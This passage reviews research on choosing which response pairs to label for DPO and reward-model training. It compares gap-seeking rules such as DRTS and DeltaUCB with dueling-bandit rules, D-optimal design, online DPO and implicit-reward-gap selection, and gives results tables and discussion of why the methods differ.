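Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's finished dataset to tune Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, by DPO, and tested the tuned model on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended chat. They also trained a separate reward model on the same data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of whether reward models score good responses above bad ones.

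### DRTS and DeltaUCB

Two of the nine rules are new. They build on the delta learning hypothesis, a 2025 proposal by Geng and colleagues that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

The estimated reward of response y is r̂(y), and its standard deviation is s(y). Each reward has a range from r̂(y) − βs(y) to r̂(y) + βs(y), where β is a constant of 1 or 2.

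- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, which is the top of one response's range minus the bottom of the other's.
- DRTS, short for double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random reward for every response from its range and takes the highest. It then draws again and takes the lowest.

Suppose the ranges in the running example are 1.8 to 2.0 for A, 1.3 to 2.3 for B and 0.1 to 0.7 for C. The largest possible gap is 2.3 − 0.1 = 2.2, so DeltaUCB compares B with C. DRTS always picks C as the lowest response, and picks A as the highest 60% of the time and B 40%.

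The table sets these choices beside those of three dueling-bandit rules from the same experiment.

| Rule | What it looks for | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| DTS (double Thompson sampling) | The highest response in each of two random draws | A against B |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and the rival most likely to beat it | A against B |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain win probability | A against B |
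| DRTS | The highest response in one draw and the lowest in another | A or B against C |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that the ranges allow | B against C |

InfoMax is based on Saha's maximum-informative-pair rule but chooses from all responses, not just the promising ones. It still doesn't choose C here because the outcome of a duel with C is fairly predictable. The range of possible win probabilities is 29 percentage points wide for A against B, 25 for B against C and 12 for A against C.

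The remaining four methods don't use the ensemble. Random selection draws two of the 30 responses. The UltraFeedback method has the judge rate four random responses and pairs the highest-rated with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 and pairs the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. DeltaQwen, which Geng and colleagues proposed, works without a judge and always labels the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred over that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

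### Large gaps work best for DPO

The table gives the results on the UltraFeedback prompts. The gains are improvements over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. That model averaged 0.506 on the four language-model benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Method | Judge's score, preferred response | Judge's score, rejected response | Mean gain after DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
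| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

After DPO, all three dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection, while DRTS and DeltaUCB gained more than twice as much as it did. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in this column as significant. When they repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average gains fell to 0.114 and 0.101, respectively, still far above the gain from random selection.

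Much of the advantage comes from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which is also judged by a language model. DRTS gained 0.259 on it, compared with 0.077 for random selection. Without this benchmark, the order stays the same but the lead is smaller, with mean gains of 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random selection and 0.013 to 0.019 for the dueling-bandit rules.

The new rules also needed fewer labels. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the dueling-bandit rules. On three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts each, the new rules gained 0.088 to 0.114, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random selection and 0.008 to 0.020 for the dueling-bandit rules.

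A rule can find large gaps only if the candidates differ in quality. DRTS did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did nearly as well as the full pool of 30.

The ranking also depends on the training algorithm. IPO and SimPO use the same kind of data as DPO but have different training objectives. With large datasets, random selection and DTS did very well under both. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best and reached their top scores with fewer pairs. DeltaQwen did much worse than it had with DPO.

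### Reward models need other pairs

DeltaQwen gave the best result after DPO and by far the worst reward model. All its pairs contrast responses from the same two models, so a reward model can fit the data by learning to recognise the larger model's responses, without learning what makes other responses good. In the linear model, this corresponds to difference vectors that mostly point the same way. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety, although they didn't test that explanation separately.

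InfoMax, by contrast, was among the worst rules for DPO, but its reward model gained 0.297, slightly more than the 0.278 from random selection. That difference is within the 0.02 that the researchers regard as noise. InfoMax beat random selection by 0.021 and 0.031 on two of the other three prompt collections and lost by 0.054 on the third.

Tuning could also account for a difference of this size. The researchers chose each ensemble-based rule's settings from a grid of 12 combinations, based on results on the same benchmarks they report, while random selection had no such settings. Across repeated runs of the two new rules, the reward-model score had a standard deviation of 0.011 to 0.025. If all 12 combinations were equally good, picking the one with the highest score would inflate the result by about 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

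The new rules' advantage for reward models is uncertain for the same reason. Across the five seeds, DRTS gained 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as random selection in the main experiment. The researchers used different settings for DPO and for reward models, which may explain part of DeltaUCB's drop from 0.339. The evidence against DTS and MaxMinLCB is more convincing, because they had the same opportunity for tuning and still produced worse reward models than random selection on all four prompt collections.

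### D-optimal selection on the last layer

None of the nine methods is an optimal design. Shen and colleagues tested an optimal design for reward models and obtained clearer gains. Their reward model is a neural network with three hidden layers that reads a fixed embedding of the prompt and response. To choose pairs, they treat the output of the last hidden layer as the features of a linear reward and look for the batch that maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information. They retrain the whole network after each batch, so the features used for selection improve along with the reward estimates.

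Searching all possible batches would take far too long, so they approximate. They start with every candidate pair included and calculate how fast the determinant changes with the weight of each one. This ranks the pairs by

p̂(1 − p̂) · bᵀM⁻¹b,

where b is the difference vector in the last-layer features, p̂ is the predicted win probability, and M is the Fisher information of all the candidates together. The score is a squared width multiplied by the predicted variance of the answer. The learner takes the pairs with the highest scores. This is fast, but it ignores overlap between the chosen pairs. A variant called past-aware D-optimal selection adds the information from earlier labels to the determinant.

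In each round, the learner chose from 20,000 candidate pairs spread over 500 prompts, so it could take several pairs from one prompt and none from another. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, and the responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Open-source reward models provided the labels in place of people.

The researchers compared eight methods, running each with five random seeds. They measured how well each trained reward model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt, and how good its top choice was according to the stand-in for people. The two D-optimal methods did best on both measures and varied less between runs. Using smaller batches and retraining more often improved these two methods further.

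One of the losing methods maximized the determinant without the factor p̂(1 − p̂), so allowing for saturation helped here. Another chose pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps, the kind that worked so well for DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

Shen and colleagues also let the learner compare responses to different prompts, which made most methods more efficient. The labels came from reward models, so the experiment doesn't show that people could make such comparisons reliably.

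Several differences could explain the contrast with InfoMax's weak result. Shen and colleagues chose among prompts, scored pairs by their contribution to the whole dataset, and measured progress after relatively few labels. InfoMax scored each pair on its own and had to take one pair from every prompt. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

### When the model writes its own candidates

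*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the selection of comparisons in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the candidate responses. At each step, the model answers a set of prompts several times, a judge labels some of the response pairs, and DPO updates the model before the next step.

Their active rule has two stages:

1. It keeps the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write. It measures this by the average negative log-probability of the model's own responses.
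2. Among these prompts, it requests labels for the pairs with the widest implicit reward margin. The implicit reward is the one that DPO derives from the model's own probabilities.

This rule chooses prompts as well as pairs, but it doesn't use a confidence set or an optimal design. Its uncertainty measure also depends on response length, because a long response has a lower total probability than a short one. The first stage may therefore favour prompts that call for long answers.

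The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges included DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; the safety-focused Beaver; and three versions of GPT-5. A trained model succeeded if the judge preferred its responses to the starting model's and its accuracy did not fall on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows four of the results, averaged over three seeds, with benchmark changes in percentage points.

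| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

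On harmlessness, active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but with GPT-5 judges it did worse than random selection in all six comparisons on harmlessness and general instructions.

The win rate alone can be misleading. In one run, a model trained with the Beaver judge gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. On harmlessness, the active rule avoided several collapses that occurred with random selection, and the researchers suggest it may help stabilise fragile training runs. The evidence for this is thin, because one collapse can dominate an average over only three seeds, and some runs with the active rule also collapsed on general instructions.

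Selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181, a factor of about 20. This is a large slowdown when a reward model labels the pairs almost instantly, but if a person needed three minutes per judgement, selection would add only about as much time as labelling one more pair.

The result covers one selection rule, two sources of data and models with at most 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues acknowledge all three limits and leave open whether rules based on diversity would do better.

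Their rule and DRTS both select pairs with wide gaps, but they had opposite results. Two differences may explain this. DRTS chose from 30 models of very different quality, whereas all the candidates in online DPO came from one model. DRTS also estimates quality with a separate ensemble, while the online rule uses the preferences of the model in training. DPO weights a pair by σ(−m), where m is the model's margin in favour of the labelled winner. If the judge picks the response that the model already favours by a margin of 2, the weight is 0.12, compared with 0.5 at a margin of zero. The online rule may therefore collect labels that mostly confirm what the model has already learned. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that modern pre-trained models need so little steering that random pairs are sufficient. None of these explanations has been tested in a controlled experiment.

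### The case for small implicit reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite kind of pair. Their method starts with an already labeled dataset and uses an existing DPO-trained model to compute an implicit reward for both responses in each pair. It keeps the 10% of pairs in which the preferred response's reward exceeds the other's by the least. A developer then trains a different model on this subset.

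The table compares the subset with a random 10% and with the full dataset. Reward-model accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. The win rate after DPO is measured on AlpacaEval 2 and corrected for response length. The DPO experiments start from the same Tulu 3 model as *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

| Dataset | Reward-model accuracy: small gap, random, full | Win rate after DPO: small gap, random, full |
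|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6%, 68.8%, 70.1% | 17.9%, 16.6%, 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9%, 71.9%, 78.1% | 20.6%, 19.6%, 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3%, 70.2%, 73.9% | 18.4%, 17.5%, 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2%, 73.9%, 75.6% | 19.9%, 18.6%, 18.7% |

The small-gap subset beat the random subset in every comparison, by 1.3 to 4.0 points for reward models and about one point after DPO. These differences are much smaller than those between selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and the tables give no margins of error. The method saves training time but no labels, because calculating the lead requires a label showing which response won.

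The method ranks gaps by their signed value, so "small" is slightly misleading. Pairs in which the existing model favours the rejected response have negative gaps and come first. If that model disagreed with the labels on 15% of pairs, the selected 10% would all be disagreements. Some would be labelling errors, and others would be cases that the existing model had failed to learn.

Qi and colleagues justify choosing pairs with small margins by the DPO weight σ(−m), which is larger when the preferred response's margin m is smaller. But they compute m with an existing model, not the one they go on to train. At the start of DPO, the new model is identical to its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The argument therefore holds only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for another. The method worked with three different selector models, which supports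 this assumption.

The results don't directly contradict the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB. Those rules choose two of 30 responses and keep every prompt, while Qi and colleagues keep the responses fixed and discard 90% of the pairs. The two gaps also measure different things, since an excellent response and a poor one can have similar implicit rewards if tuning changed their probabilities by similar factors. A developer could combine the methods by forming pairs with a large difference in quality and then keeping those that an existing model gets wrong.

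Qi and colleagues also tested SDPO, a method that prefers large margins with low uncertainty. Its models had win rates 1.3 to 3.1 points lower than models trained with their own method, so large gaps are not always better, even for DPO. To settle the question, researchers would have to use each kind of gap to choose pairs from the same candidates, then train the same model on each set.

### Explanations for the failure of the bandit rules

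The most natural explanation for the results of DTS and MaxMinLCB is that low regret is the wrong goal for a dataset. As expected from the theory, both rules compared excellent responses with each other, and their average score gaps were only 0.27 and 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. MaxMin's preferred responses scored about the same as those of DTS, but its rejected responses were far worse, and its gain after DPO was 0.111, compared with 0.023 for DTS. This is good evidence that the choice of opponent matters, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

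Minimizing regret can't fully explain the poor results after DPO, because InfoMax doesn't try to minimize regret and did just as badly. Its preferred responses scored only 3.67 on average, barely more than the rejected responses under random selection. The ensemble was most uncertain about responses from small, erratic models, so InfoMax kept choosing them. DPO then trained the model to prefer mediocre text to slightly worse text. Comparisons between mediocre responses can still be useful for training a reward model, which fits InfoMax's better result there. The experiment shows that DPO and reward models benefit from different pairs, but it doesn't show why.

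The judge's lack of random noise is a less likely explanation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing A with B in the running example would pick the worse response 47.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for A against C. A noiseless judge removes these errors, which helps close comparisons the most, so replacing it with people would probably widen the gap between the rules. However, close verdicts may depend on the judge's consistent biases, such as favoring a certain style, and more labels from the same judge would not average these out. None of the four studies varied the amount of noise alone. Oh and colleagues varied the judge's quality, and their active rule showed no consistent advantage with weak or strong judges.

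The uncertainty estimates may also be at fault. The rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* calculate a range for each response's reward and combine the two ranges, which can overstate the uncertainty about the gap between them. Suppose three networks in the ensemble give A rewards of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.3, and B rewards of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2. A leads by 0.1 in all three, but each response's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, so with β = 1 the combined range for the gap runs from about −0.55 to 0.75. A linear confidence set avoids this problem because it measures uncertainty along the difference vector. Melikidze and colleagues penalize networks whose rewards drift away from zero, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They leave other uncertainty estimates to future work, so the effect on their results is unknown.

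*ActiveUltraFeedback* also doesn't test the choice of which prompts to label, one of the main decisions in the theory of optimal design. Every rule had to label exactly one pair for each prompt, so even random selection covered all the prompts. ODPO might skip most prompts and label a few informative pairs many times. The poor results of the dueling-bandit rules are therefore little evidence of how such a design would perform. Melikidze and colleagues name prompt selection as a possible extension.

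### Labels from people

None of these four studies collected new human labels. Qi and colleagues came closest, by reusing human choices from the SHP dataset and, in a further test, from Anthropic's data. On Anthropic's data, a reward model trained on their 10% subset was 70.5% accurate, compared with 68.0% for a random 10% and 71.1% for the full dataset.

Researchers can use recorded labels to test rules that choose among existing pairs, but usually not rules that choose which responses to pair. If a dataset contains one labelled pair for each prompt, it has no label for a comparison between one of those responses and a third. Researchers therefore test rules such as DRTS with artificial judges, which can label any pair on demand.

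*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear reward to learn one user's taste from choices between generated images. Its query design treats every option as equally likely to win, which for pairs amounts to leaving out the factor p(1 − p), as ODPO does. The method needed fewer queries than random selection. The simulated users followed either a known reward or the choices of GPT-4.1-mini, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people who tire, change their minds or have no clear preference.
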